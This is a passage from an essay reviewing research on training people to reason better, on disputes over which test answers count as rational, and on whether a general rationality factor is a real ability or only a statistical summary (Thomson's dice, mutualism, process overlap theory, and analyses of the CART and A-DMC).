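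How long such gains last is less certain. Drawing on earlier work, including the 1990 experiment, Bishop et al. (2026) conclude in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* that successful training usually reduces a bias only modestly and only for a few weeks.

### Decision lessons in a history course

Jacobson, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *Improved Learning in U.S. History and Decision Competence with Decision-Focused Curriculum*, tested something closer to general training in decision-making. They randomly assigned the tenth-grade students at an Oregon high school to ordinary history classes or to ones that included about 15 hours on how to make decisions. The second group analysed the goals, options, uncertainties and trade-offs of people in the past. In one class they played steelworkers deciding whether to strike.

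At the beginning and end of the course, all the students took a battery with the same six tasks as the A-DMC. The lessons did not teach these tasks, so any gain would be transfer to quite different tasks. But the students took no later test to show whether any gain lasted.

Scores rose by .13 among the 100 students in the decision classes and by .08 among the 178 others. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. It would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

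Even this small gain may not be due to the lessons. Only two teachers taught the decision classes, and the researchers chose them partly because they were willing to change how they taught. Their students also learned more history, as we would expect if they were simply better teachers. Jacobson and colleagues reply that the gain in decision scores remained after they adjusted for the gain in history. But that adjustment accounts for better teaching only if better teaching would have raised both scores in the same students. The published result is also only an overall score, so we can't tell whether students improved on all six tasks or mainly on one.

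### Games that teach people about their biases

The largest effects come from computer games. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two games and two videos. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes judgments prone to bias. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player gets personal feedback and practice problems. The games took about an hour and the videos half an hour.

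The first game and video covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot, and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. The second pair covered anchoring, judging by resemblance to a stereotype, and assuming that others think and feel as one does. In each experiment about 240 people completed the training, and about 195 of them took another test 8 or 12 weeks later. The table shows how far their bias scores fell from their starting levels.

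| Training | Fall in bias straight afterwards | Fall at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

These changes were large and lasting, but neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests more than once. Some measures are also easy to coach. For example, people who have just learned that most people think they are less biased than others will probably stop saying this about themselves.

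Morewedge and colleagues tested for transfer by measuring confirmation bias with six kinds of problem, three of which the game taught. Immediately after the game, people had improved about equally on the taught and untaught problems. Eight weeks later they had kept more of their improvement on the untaught problems than on the taught ones, though the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

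The taught and untaught problems may not have been as separate as this suggests. In a later paper by some of the same researchers, the card task is one of the three problems the game teaches, but in 2015 the researchers appear to have counted it as untaught. If so, part of the apparent transfer came from direct teaching.

### A decision without a reminder

The usual objection to such training, made by Kahneman among others, is that people may learn to correct a bias when a test prompts them to look for it, then forget about it in real life. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried to answer this objection with the first game in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They offered the game as free training to business students at HEC Paris, who signed up for sessions within a 20-day period. Some students had already played it and others had not when a teacher in one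 of their ordinary courses set an unannounced exercise that was not connected to the training.

Each student played the head of a motor-racing team deciding whether to race and risk an expensive engine failure or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The financial case favours racing, but two graphs, read together, show that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather. The problem is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

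Of the 182 students who had already had the training, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet had it. On these figures, the training changed the decision of one student in seven or eight. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019) reported that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which matches the percentages above (a drop of 13.4 points from 72.2%).

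The researchers did not assign students at random, so those who chose early sessions may have differed from the rest. The effect remained after they controlled for grades and CRT scores. It also appeared among the 94 students who played within three days of the exercise, before or after it. It is less clear whether the effect lasted. Among the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, which is 9 points below the untrained group, but the margin of error is about 15 points.

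It is also unclear what the students learned. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07) and were less confident in their decisions. But they did not write significantly more arguments against racing, and they were no more likely to mention the temperature, which is what makes racing a mistake, or to base an argument on it. The training may have made them wary of a tempting plan without making them better at finding the evidence against it.

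Sellier and colleagues considered whether the training had simply made students more cautious. The effect remained significant when they controlled for confidence, but only just (p = .047). A better check would be a second exercise in which the evidence favoured the bolder option. Trained students would then take the risk if they had learned to test their assumptions rather than merely become cautious.

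### Training general abilities

If good decisions depend on a general capacity, strengthening that capacity should improve decisions of every kind. Zwilling, Daugherty and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Enhanced decision-making through multimodal training*, with 160 adults whose average age was 24. For 16 weeks, participants did intensive fitness training alone, with cognitive training, or with both cognitive training and mindfulness meditation. The cognitive training consisted of games that exercise abilities such as working memory. A control group practised searching for objects on a screen and detecting changes.

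The researchers grouped the A-DMC tasks into three skills. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better each group did than the control group by the end, after adjusting for starting scores. Only the differences of .38 or more were statistically significant.

| Training | Judging the value of outcomes | Judging how likely they are | Combining information into a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
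| Fitness | .00 | .73 | .47 |
| Fitness and cognitive | .38 | .40 | .18 |
| Fitness, cognitive and meditation | .62 | .16 | .06 |

If training had strengthened a general capacity, all three skills should have improved. Instead, fitness training raised two of them and left the third unchanged, while the group that also had cognitive training and meditation improved only on the third. With nine comparisons, some will probably look significant by chance, and only the results of .73 and .62 survive a strict correction. The control group's scores fell on all three measures, which makes the other groups look better. On judging likelihood, for example, the fitness group rose from .73 to .76 while the control group fell from .73 to .70, so half of the gap came from the decline. Zwilling and colleagues report consistent results when comparing only the three trained groups with one another.

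Bruine de Bruin and colleagues cite this study as evidence that training core cognitive abilities improves decision-making competence. But no group had cognitive training alone, and adding it to fitness training did not raise the average gain. That comparison is somewhat biased against cognitive training, since the combined group had 28 fitness sessions and the fitness-only group had 48.

Teaching people a strategy seems more promising. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Rosi, Vecchi and Cavallini taught some older people to ask themselves questions such as what the main information is. This improved their scores on applying decision rules more than general memory training did.

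### Rules, habits or narrow skills?

Most of these results fit the idea that people learn rules that apply widely. If so, a lesson on sample size should improve judgments about slot machines, colleges and baseball, because the same rule applies to all three, but it should not help anyone ignore a sunk cost.

The forecasting tournament supports this account outside the classroom. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in forecasting principles, such as starting from how often similar events happen, made forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group. The advantage appeared in all four years of the tournament, on questions about many different countries and events.

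If reflection is a general habit, training people to question one kind of answer should also protect them against errors the training never mentioned. Morewedge and colleagues could have tested this by giving each game's players the bias tests for the other game, but they tested players only on the biases their own game covered. The small gain in the history course is the closest thing to positive evidence.

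In Sellier and colleagues' study, trained students averaged 2.44 out of 3 on the CRT, compared with 2.18 for the others. Since the students chose when to train, the game may have raised their scores, or the difference may have already existed. Either way, CRT scores did not predict who chose to race. The second-chance experiment with the CRT also showed that a habit of checking has limited value without the relevant knowledge.

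Thorndike's view that skills are narrow explains some of the failures. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge, according to studies that Morewedge and colleagues cite. But Thorndike's view doesn't explain how a 25-minute lesson with examples about sport could improve people's reasoning about lotteries. People's ability to notice that a rule applies seems to be the narrow part, which would explain why students used statistics to explain the random menu but not the ordinary one.

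Learned rules could also produce some of the correlations that look like a general factor. Someone who studies psychology or medicine learns about sample size, base rates and the laws of probability in the same few years, so their scores on several tests would rise together even if knowing one rule didn't help with problems that need another. These scores would then correlate among adults who had studied different subjects, and less so among students on the same course.

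## Who decides which answers count as rational?

The researchers who design the tests decide which answers count as rational, using standards from logic, probability theory and the theory of rational choice. Nobody disputes that the ball costs 5 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. But psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about the answers scored as correct in the Linda problem, the disease problem, sunk-cost problems and some base-rate problems.

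These disputes matter for a general factor because if researchers counted the opposite answer to a task as correct, that task's correlations with all the others would change sign. IQ tests rarely raise this problem, since people agree on what a word means or which blocks match a pattern.

### Linda and the meaning of "probable"

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (1996) disputes the standard used to judge answers to the Linda problem. He was replying to Kahneman and Tversky, who had defended their work against his criticism that year.

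He objects to applying the laws of probability to Linda without first arguing that they apply. Some statisticians hold that a probability is how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. Linda is one woman, who either is a bank teller or isn't, so on this view the laws don't apply to her.

Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that people do apply the laws of probability to individuals when the logic is clear. Most people would agree, for example, that someone is more likely to die within a year than within a week. Gigerenzer replied that following a rule in one case doesn't commit anyone to following it in all. If a patient is close to death, a sensible person might answer "within a week", taking the choice to be between this week and the rest of the year.

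A strict ban on probabilities for single events would be impractical, since doctors and insurers have to judge individual cases. Such judgments can also be checked as a group, because events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. But *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* argues that Gigerenzer's position is milder than his opponents thought. He accepts that there are standards for single cases, but objects that researchers took particular ones for granted.

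Gigerenzer also objects that researchers choose a rule and then write a story around it. If only the conjunction rule matters, a test-taker doesn't need to read the description of Linda. Gigerenzer thinks sensible people use the description to work out what the question means. In ordinary English "probable" can mean "plausible", and the feminist bank teller is the more plausible character. He also cites studies suggesting that 20 to 50% of people take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. Suppose 5 of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and 4 of the 5 are feminists. People who take "bank teller" to exclude feminists are comparing 4 women with 1, so they are right to call the feminist bank teller more probable.

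Tversky and Kahneman had tested this explanation in 1983 by changing the shorter option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error rate fell from 85% to 57%, so misreading explains some of the errors but probably not most of them. Gigerenzer reports that asking how many women out of a given number fit each description cuts the error rate to 20% or less.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that people make the same error with frequencies. In one study, people estimated that a few pages of a novel would contain more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although the second group includes the first. Gigerenzer answered that this happens only when people don't see the two questions together.

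The trouble with testing individuals is that someone who answers wrongly because they don't grasp the rule gets the same score as someone who grasps it but reads the question differently.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

The A-DMC's framing task counts any gap between a person's two ratings as an error. In 2006 the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that wordings can be logically equivalent and still convey different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random.

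In one experiment, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one until each was half full. They were more likely to choose the cup that had started full when asked for the "half-empty" cup than when asked for the "half-full" one. Speakers also tend to describe a cup as half empty if it was full before. Similarly, a doctor who says that 80% of patients survive an operation may be hinting that this is a good result. A patient who likes the operation better after hearing this than after hearing that 20% die may simply be responding to that hint.

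Other critics found a second difference between the two versions of the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. On those readings, the certain option is not the same in both versions.

These arguments are strongest when different people see different wordings. Someone who has seen both has all the information that either conveys, and so has less excuse for rating the options differently. But test-takers often see the second version much later and may not remember the first. The arguments also don't show that information conveyed by the wording explains the whole framing effect, or that people who show larger effects are better at picking up that information.

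### When it pays to honour a sunk cost

In 1989 the accounting researchers Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut showed how a manager can gain by continuing a failing project. If finishing a project would cost a firm $2 million more and bring in $1.5 million, stopping would save the firm $500,000. But stopping would also reveal that the manager judged badly at the start, which might cost the manager $800,000 in future pay. Continuing would then be better for the manager but worse for the firm.

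This example shows that a test item may leave out some of the consequences. It doesn't refute the principle that only future consequences matter, because a damaged reputation is a future consequence. Few people would worry about their reputation with the jeweller in the ring problem, but in a problem about abandoning a joint project or walking out of a play with a friend, a test-taker might reasonably imagine what others would think, and would lose marks for doing so.

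### Could everyone be rational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment can show people to be irrational, because the standards of rationality ultimately rest on ordinary people's intuitions. In his account, philosophers justify a rule of reasoning by checking it against people's considered judgments about particular cases, and they revise the rule if it conflicts with too many of those judgments.

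A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason has to start from the same intuitions that the standard of rationality is based on, so the description and the standard must agree. Linguists similarly work out the grammar of English from the judgments of English speakers. A speaker can make a slip, but it makes no sense to say that English speakers in general have the wrong grammar. Cohen attributed errors in experiments to causes outside the reasoning ability itself, such as lapses of attention and misleading wording, or to researchers applying the wrong rule.

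Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already objected to this way of justifying rules. Some people still accept the gambler's fallacy after thinking about it, so if considered judgment were the final test, the fallacy would be a sound rule for them. Stich and Nisbett proposed relying on the considered judgment of experts instead, but that avoids the problem only if there is some way to tell who the experts are.

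Correlations between tests also bear on Cohen's view. Stanovich and West argued in 2000 that if errors were passing lapses, making one would not predict making another. In two of their studies, several reasoning tasks, including the card task and judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions, correlated at .25 to .40. But these correlations could also arise because some people may be prone to lapses on every task. A stronger reply to Cohen is that people repeat the same error on similar problems. Otherwise, most of Teovanovic and colleagues' measures of individual biases could not have been as reliable as they were. People could still repeat an error because they read a type of question in an unintended way.

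### Does inconsistency cost anything?

If breaking the rules made people worse off, that would be a reason to accept the rules whatever anyone's intuitions were. The traditional argument that it does is the "money pump". Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap B for A, then a little to swap A for C, and a little more to swap C for B. They end up with B again and less money.

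In 2016, Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig searched the research literature and found little evidence that people who violate rules of consistency are poorer, less healthy or less happy as a result. A money pump works only if someone keeps offering the trades and the victim never notices, which must be rare. The psychologist Peter Ayton made a similar point about honey bees, which choose between flowers in this circular way. Bees have done well for millions of years, and Ayton suggested that the rule is at fault.

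The review is weaker evidence than it may seem, because few researchers had looked for these costs. Choi and colleagues found that people who chose more consistently had wealthier households, but this can't show that inconsistency made anyone poorer. The costs probably depend on which rule is broken. Preferring a gamble with clearly worse odds and prizes loses money on average, whereas rating the same disease programme differently on two occasions may cost nothing.

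### What able people answer

Stanovich and West proposed settling disputes over which answer is rational by comparing the people who give each one. They drew on Paul Slovic and Tversky, who suggested in 1974 that the better people understand a sound rule, the more readily they accept it. If so, more able and more reflective people should be more likely to give the correct answer. Scores on ability tests tend to correlate positively (the "positive manifold"), so if the people who give the answer scored as correct tend to have lower ability, that is a reason to suspect the scoring.

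They compared the ability of American university students who gave different answers, mostly using SAT scores, which then had a maximum of 1,600.

| Problem | Scored answer | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | The shorter description is at least as probable | 82 points above the others (29 of 150 students) |
| Card task about travel destinations | The two cards that could break the rule | 83 points above the others (17 of 214) |
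| Disease problem | The same choice under both wordings | More able than those who switched |
| Virus test | About 2% | Less able than those who said over 90% |
| Taxi accident | About 41% | Less able than those who said over 70% |

The first three rows support Kahneman and Tversky. If students chose the feminist bank teller because they read the question cleverly, the cleverest students should have chosen it most often, but they chose it least often.

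The evidence for these standards is only that the answer scored as correct becomes more common as ability rises. Among students in the top quarter for ability, 56% got the Linda problem wrong and 82% failed a card problem, so going by their majority answer would mean rejecting both standards.

### The problems where better reasoners did worse

The last two rows of the table show the opposite pattern. In the virus problem, 1 person in 1,000 has HIV. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it. Of 1,000 people picked at random, 1 has the virus and tests positive, and about 50 others test positive by mistake, so someone who tests positive has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of having it.

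In the taxi problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. By this calculation, the chance that the cab was blue is 12 in 29, or 41%.

In both problems, the students who relied mainly on the test or the witness were more able than those whose answers were close to the one scored as correct. Burgoyne and colleagues found the same reversal with their skin cancer problem. Students who gave the high answer to the virus problem relied more on statistics in everyday problems, such as whether to choose a car based on a large survey or one friend's bad experience, so they weren't ignoring statistics in general.

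Stanovich and West (1998), in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, found a similar result with a task that required no calculation. About 350 students imagined being a doctor whose patient has a red rash, and chose the facts they would need to judge whether the patient had a disease called Digirosa. The answer scored as correct includes the share of people who have Digirosa (the base rate) and how common the rash is among people with and without the disease.

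The 54% of students who asked how common the rash is among healthy people scored 17 points higher on both the mathematics and verbal SAT than those who did not ask. The 42% who asked for the base rate scored no higher in mathematics than those who did not, and 17 points lower on the verbal SAT. Philosophers dispute the use of base rates in such problems much more than the use of the other facts, so higher scores went with asking for the less disputed information.

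One explanation is that researchers applied the wrong rule. Gigerenzer (2001) argues that a standard has to start from the situation, including the group people compare the case with. In the taxi problem, the choice of group is debatable because the share of blue cabs in the whole city may differ from their share on that street at night. A witness who knows that most cabs are green may also have already taken that into account.

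That explanation fails for the virus problem. The problem says that the person was picked at random, so the base rate applies, and anyone can check the answer by counting. In a reply to Stanovich and West, the psychologist Jonathan Baron argued more generally that standards are justified by analysis, not by agreement, even among clever people.

The wording probably caused much of the reversal. When Stanovich and West removed the term "false positive rate" from the virus problem, the pattern partly reversed. A student could easily take a false positive rate of 5% to mean that 5% of positive results are wrong, which would make 95% the right answer. So the method seems to have detected a badly written question, which is useful, but the result was no reason to abandon the rule.

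### Is the argument circular?

Ayton compared Stanovich and West's method to an election "where votes are weighted according to IQ". Students with high SAT scores have usually learned more of the mathematics that the researchers use to score the problems, and they may be better at guessing which answer a test question is meant to elicit. Their agreement with the researchers could therefore reflect shared training rather than the correctness of the standard.

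When Stanovich and West asked about frequencies rather than probabilities in problems like the Linda problem, the difference in ability between students who followed the conjunction rule and those who broke it shrank or disappeared. Less able students could apply the rule once the question was clearly about numbers of people, so much of the original difference may have come from how students read the question.

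Researchers can treat the answer that able people prefer as the rational one for a single disputed problem without circularity, because the answers to the SAT questions that measure ability are not in dispute. The method becomes circular if they use it to build a rationality test and then study how the test correlates with intelligence. If they drop or rescore every task on which able people do worse, the remaining tasks will all correlate positively with ability, and so will tend to correlate positively with one another. Positive correlations among tasks selected this way are weaker evidence for a general factor than positive correlations among all the tasks the researchers tried.

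Researchers do not consistently use correlation with ability to judge whether a standard of rationality is right. Stanovich and West wrote that even the absence of a correlation might be a sign of the wrong standard. In their own studies, overconfidence and myside bias both have negligible correlations with ability. Yet Stanovich and his colleagues (2013) call avoiding myside bias a rational thinking skill that intelligence tests miss. That view is reasonable, since judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion is a poor way to find out what is true, but this argument does not depend on who shows the bias.

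### Asking people which rules they accept

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck judged participants' choices by the participants' own standards instead of experts'. They asked each person which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with money depending on the answer. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries. When a person's choices broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule, or leave both as they were.

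Many people accepted the standard rules, and many of them changed their choices to follow those rules. By their own standards, their original choices were mistakes. At least for choices between lotteries, this is a good answer to the complaint that researchers impose rules on people who don't accept them.

It doesn't settle every case. Slovic and Tversky had given people written arguments for and against independence, the rule about gambles that the common ratio effect violates. People found the case against the rule at least as convincing, and few changed their choices to follow it. Presenting both sides may matter, because a rule can look obvious when stated generally but less so in an example built to make it unattractive. Some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants may also have changed their answers to avoid looking inconsistent after someone pointed out a contradiction.

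The method could be used to score tests more fairly, by counting a violation as an error only when the test-taker accepts the rule. But two people could then make identical choices and get different scores, and someone who accepted no rules would be scored as making no errors.

### Whose goals?

Even if everyone agreed on the rules, a test's designer would still have to choose a goal to score answers against. The ring problem assumes that the buyer wants to pay as little as possible, and a test of choices between sooner and later rewards assumes that the person can afford to wait. Someone who must pay the rent tomorrow has a good reason to take $50 today over $100 next month. Instrumental rationality means serving one's own goals, but a test with a preset goal measures how well people pursue the designer's.

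Economists' consistency tests let people have any goals they like, but they still depend on some judgment about which preferences are reasonable. The philosopher John Broome pointed out in 1990 that anyone can explain away an inconsistency by describing the options in more detail. Suppose someone prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear, and a pear to an apple. They could say that an apple taken in place of an orange is not the same as an apple turned down for a pear. With enough distinctions of this kind, no set of choices is inconsistent. Broome concluded that a theory of rational choice needs principles about which differences are reasonable to care about, and these principles limit what a rational person can want.

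Differences in people's goals would also usually make the correlations between tests look weaker, because some of the differences in their scores would reflect what they want instead of their skill.

Researchers could test something closer to the ordinary meaning of rationality by asking people what they want and later checking whether their choices served those goals. But someone who wanted only a quiet life would tend to score higher than someone who wanted to cure a disease, unless the researchers could also judge how hard each goal was to reach.

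## Would a shared factor be an ability or only an average?

A shared factor could be an ability that makes people do well on rationality tests, or only an average of how well they did. Correlations between tests can't show which it is, because several different causes would produce the same correlations. Psychologists have argued about the same question for g, the general factor of intelligence, for more than a century. They have at least shown that very different sets of mental tests yield the same g, and a rationality factor would also need to stay the same across different sets of tests.

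### Thermometers and economic indexes

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the two interpretations with a thermometer and an economic index. Readings from several cheap thermometers in many places rise and fall together, and a factor analysis would recover the temperature that causes them. An economic index rises when many companies do well, but it only summarises their results and doesn't cause them.

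Kovacs and Conway (2019) think g is an index, like socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and social standing. Nobody has a high income because of a high socioeconomic status, and in their view it is just as wrong to say that people do well on mental tests because of a high g.

If a single ability causes people's scores on rationality tests, the tests are interchangeable measures of it. Designers should drop a test that barely correlates with the others, because it measures the ability poorly. Strengthening the ability would improve every score. If the shared factor is only an average, it is like a decathlon total. Dropping the shot put would change what the total means, even if shot put results correlated poorly with running results, and athletes can raise their totals only by improving at particular events.

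A factor also describes differences between people, not what happens in anyone's mind. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that the last survivor of a global disaster could still think but would have no g, because there would be nobody to differ from. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well at mentally rotating shapes, but it doesn't follow that one person uses the same ability for both. Brain damage can harm verbal ability and leave spatial ability intact, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway accept that supporters of g could reply that the damage affects only narrower abilities.

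### Thomson's dice

Spearman thought a certain pattern in a table of correlations proved there was a general factor. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced the same pattern using dice, without a general factor.

In Thomson's experiment, each "test score" was the total rolled on a set of dice. To make two tests overlap, he left some dice on the table after the first throw and counted them towards both scores. The expected correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each test. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with 5 in common, so they should correlate 5 / √(20 × 21), or .24.

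Thomson designed ten tests that used 145 dice between them. 109 dice counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but never more than five. He compared the expected correlations between these tests with those from a design in which 19 dice counted towards all ten. The correlations differed by only .016 on average, and he estimated that researchers would need to test more than 1,000 people to begin to tell the designs apart.

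Thomson and his students also threw 5,220 dice to imitate 36 boys taking the ten tests. Spearman's criterion should be close to 1 if there is a general factor, and the dice gave 1.04. He said that the mathematics left open whether general ability was real.

In a later version of the theory, the mind contains a large pool of small processes, which he called bonds, and each test draws on some of them at random. The expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of the shares of the pool they use. If test A uses 64% of the pool, test B 36% and test C 25%, the expected correlations are .48 for A and B, .40 for A and C, and .30 for B and C. A single factor with loadings of .8, .6 and .5 produced the same correlations in the earlier example. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different accounts of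 how the brain works.

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) objects that a process which can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, and that Thomson therefore only cut g into small parts. This is a fair criticism of Thomson's later version, but it has less force against the dice experiment, where nothing contributed to more than half of the tests.

Thomson's idea fits rationality tests well, because they share some ingredients and not others. The Linda problem and base-rate problems both require some understanding of probability, while the CRT and the task of applying decision rules both require careful calculation. Overlaps like these, even small ones, could make most of the correlations positive even if no ingredient were common to all the tests. Two tasks that each drew on 20 equally important skills or pieces of knowledge would correlate at .15, the average for the A-DMC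 at age 30, if they had only 3 in common.

### Skills that help one another grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities correlate because they help one another develop, a process they call mutualism. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which make better use of memory. Van der Maas and colleagues compare this to lakes, where clean water, more plants and more fish may tend to occur together because each helps the others, with no general "lake quality" behind them.

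In their model, each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and the other abilities add to its growth. Once growth stops, the equations reduce to:

final level of an ability = its own limit + the sum of (link strength × final level) over all the other abilities

The simulation covered 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Without links between abilities, each ability would grow to its own limit. The limits averaged 3 and were uncorrelated, so a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for another. With a strength of .05 for every link, the average final level is 12, because 3 + 15 × .05 × 12 = 12. On average, then, 9 of the 12 points come from an ability's links with the other 15.

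The abilities didn't correlate without the links between them, but with the links the correlations were about .5 and a single factor fitted the data well. This is because, in the equation, raising a person's limit for one ability by 1 raises that ability by about 1.14 and each of the other 15 by about 0.19. Two people can have the same high average, one because of an exceptional memory and the other because of an exceptional gift for language.

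If all the links are equally strong, the model implies the same correlations as a factor on which every test loads equally. Some other arrangements, such as links in a circle, don't match any factor model, so correlations can rule out some versions of the model but not the one with equal links.

Gilles Gignac, an intelligence researcher, argued that if mutualism were true, correlations between abilities would be low in young children and grow over time, but that g is stable from about age 3. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong.

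Mutualism could also explain the weak correlations between rationality tests. In the same model, links of .05 among only six skills would produce correlations of about .14, close to the A-DMC's average. Such links might exist, since someone who understands probability, for example, may learn more from finding out that a confident guess was wrong. But links this weak would be hard to detect in a training experiment, because raising one skill by 10 points would raise each of the others by only about 0.6. So the scarcity of evidence that training people to avoid one error helps them avoid others doesn't rule out mutualism.

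### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is similar to Thomson's, but they specify which processes the tests share. These are mainly executive processes, which keep a person focused on a goal and hold back automatic responses. Someone who loses track of the instructions will fail a verbal item as easily as a spatial one. Weak executive processes therefore make failure likely on almost any test, but strong ones don't guarantee success, because a vocabulary test still requires knowing the words.

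The theory explains some facts that a single ability doesn't obviously explain. Correlations between mental tests are stronger among people of lower ability, whom the bottleneck affects most. People's worst performances on a task also predict g better than their best ones, perhaps because lapses of attention often cause bad performances.

The theory does not require any one process to be involved in every test, but data simulated under its assumptions still show a strong general factor. Some intelligence researchers do not accept that g is only a summary. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, a reply to the theory, suggests that what the tests share might be a summary of many biological processes but is probably a real cause at the psychological level.

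A bottleneck of this kind would naturally explain why scores on puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer correlate, and it fits Burgoyne and colleagues' results on attention control. If the theory extends to rationality, tasks that demand little attention should correlate weakly with these puzzles, and correlations should be weaker among university students than among less able people. The studies of students did find low correlations, but the narrower range of ability among students would also produce them.

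### What a total score on the CART means

Stanovich treats rationality as a composite. He told Visser that he did not expect the CART to produce a factor like g, because its subtests require different knowledge and involve different ways of avoiding mental effort. He also said that researchers should interpret the total score cautiously.

Stanovich compared rationality to driving skill. If braking, cornering, city driving and knowledge of the road rules all affect how many accidents a driver has, they are all part of driving skill, whether they form one factor or fifty. If two of them correlated very strongly, testers could save time by measuring only one, but both would still be part of good driving. Similarly, he argues that research in cognitive science, rather than correlations between subtests, determines what belongs to rational thinking.

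Researchers can compare driving skills by their effect on accidents. If poor braking caused more accidents than poor cornering, they could give braking more weight. The CART's designers had no such common measure for allotting its points.

The CART's subtests have more in common than Stanovich's remarks suggest. The first principal component explained 30.7% of the variance in the 20 subtests, and the first four explained 48.6%. Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized "g"*, reports that the ability tests in Carroll's collection correlated .29 on average, so the first component explains about 35% of their variance. In five studies that added sensory tests, such as telling sounds apart, the first component explained an average of only 23.8%. The CART's 30.7% is between these two figures, but the percentage also depends on the number of tests in a battery.

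Another estimate comes from the CART, whose total score, based on 20 subtests, has a reliability of .86. Spearman's formula for lengthening a test, applied in reverse, gives an average correlation of about .24 between the subtests. That is well above the A-DMC's .15 and not far below Carroll's .29.

Intelligence accounts for some of this. If all the subtests count equally, the CART total's correlation with a short ability test implies that intelligence alone would make the subtests correlate about .13, roughly half of the .24. The subtests may also share something else that explains the rest, though a fuller IQ test might account for part of it.

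Even so, a total score is a poor guide to any particular skill. The first component leaves about 70% of the variance in the subtests unexplained, so two people with the same total can have very different strengths. Kovacs and Conway recommend that IQ testers report a profile of separate abilities when a person's scores differ widely, and the case for reporting a profile is stronger for the CART.

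Stanovich expects universities to use a finished version of the test to check whether their teaching makes students more rational. An average score could serve that purpose, but it might rise because students improved on only one or two subtests, such as probability, while their other scores stayed the same.

### The A-DMC as a network

Peng and colleagues analysed the A-DMC without assuming any underlying factor. They recruited people from five communities in China, including one for university staff and their families and one for resettled villagers. The 339 who completed the test were aged 18 to 51, with education ranging from middle school or less to postgraduate degrees.

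The researchers drew the six tasks as a network. The link between two tasks is the correlation that remains after holding the other four constant, and the method sets very weak links to zero. Fourteen of the 15 possible links were positive, and only the one between framing and sunk costs was missing. The strongest, .37, connected framing with applying decision rules. For each task, the table shows the share of its variance predicted by the tasks linked to it, and the total strength of its links on a scale where the average task scores 0.

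| Task | Variance predicted | Strength of links |
|---|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | 40% | 0.88 |
| Resistance to framing | 37% | 1.04 |
| Recognising social norms | 31% | 0.21 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | 28% | 0.31 |
| Consistency in risk perception | 19% | −1.31 |
| Under/overconfidence | 18% | −1.13 |

Decision rules and framing were the most central tasks. Peng and colleagues suggest that training people on central tasks could improve their performance on the others too. That would follow only if the links between tasks were causal, and they acknowledge that data from a single occasion can't show which task affects which. The results also don't count against a general factor. If one ability lay behind all six tasks, every pair would still be positively linked after holding the others constant, but a weak link could easily have been estimated as zero.

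The study's ordinary correlations are more surprising than its network. They average about .33, which is more than twice the .15 among the American participants at age 30 and similar to the correlations between ability tests. By the formula used earlier for comparing batteries, total scores on two sets of six such tasks would correlate about .75, almost the same as for ability tests.

This is some of the best evidence for a strong general factor in the A-DMC, but schooling could explain much of it. People with postgraduate degrees probably did better on most of the tasks than people who had left school early, which would make scores on the tasks correlate. The researchers did not hold education constant in the network or give an intelligence test. The testing conditions may also have strengthened the correlations by reducing careless answers and therefore measurement error. Participants answered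 one item at a time on a laptop in a supervised room and earned about $24 for finishing.

### Stankov's conditions

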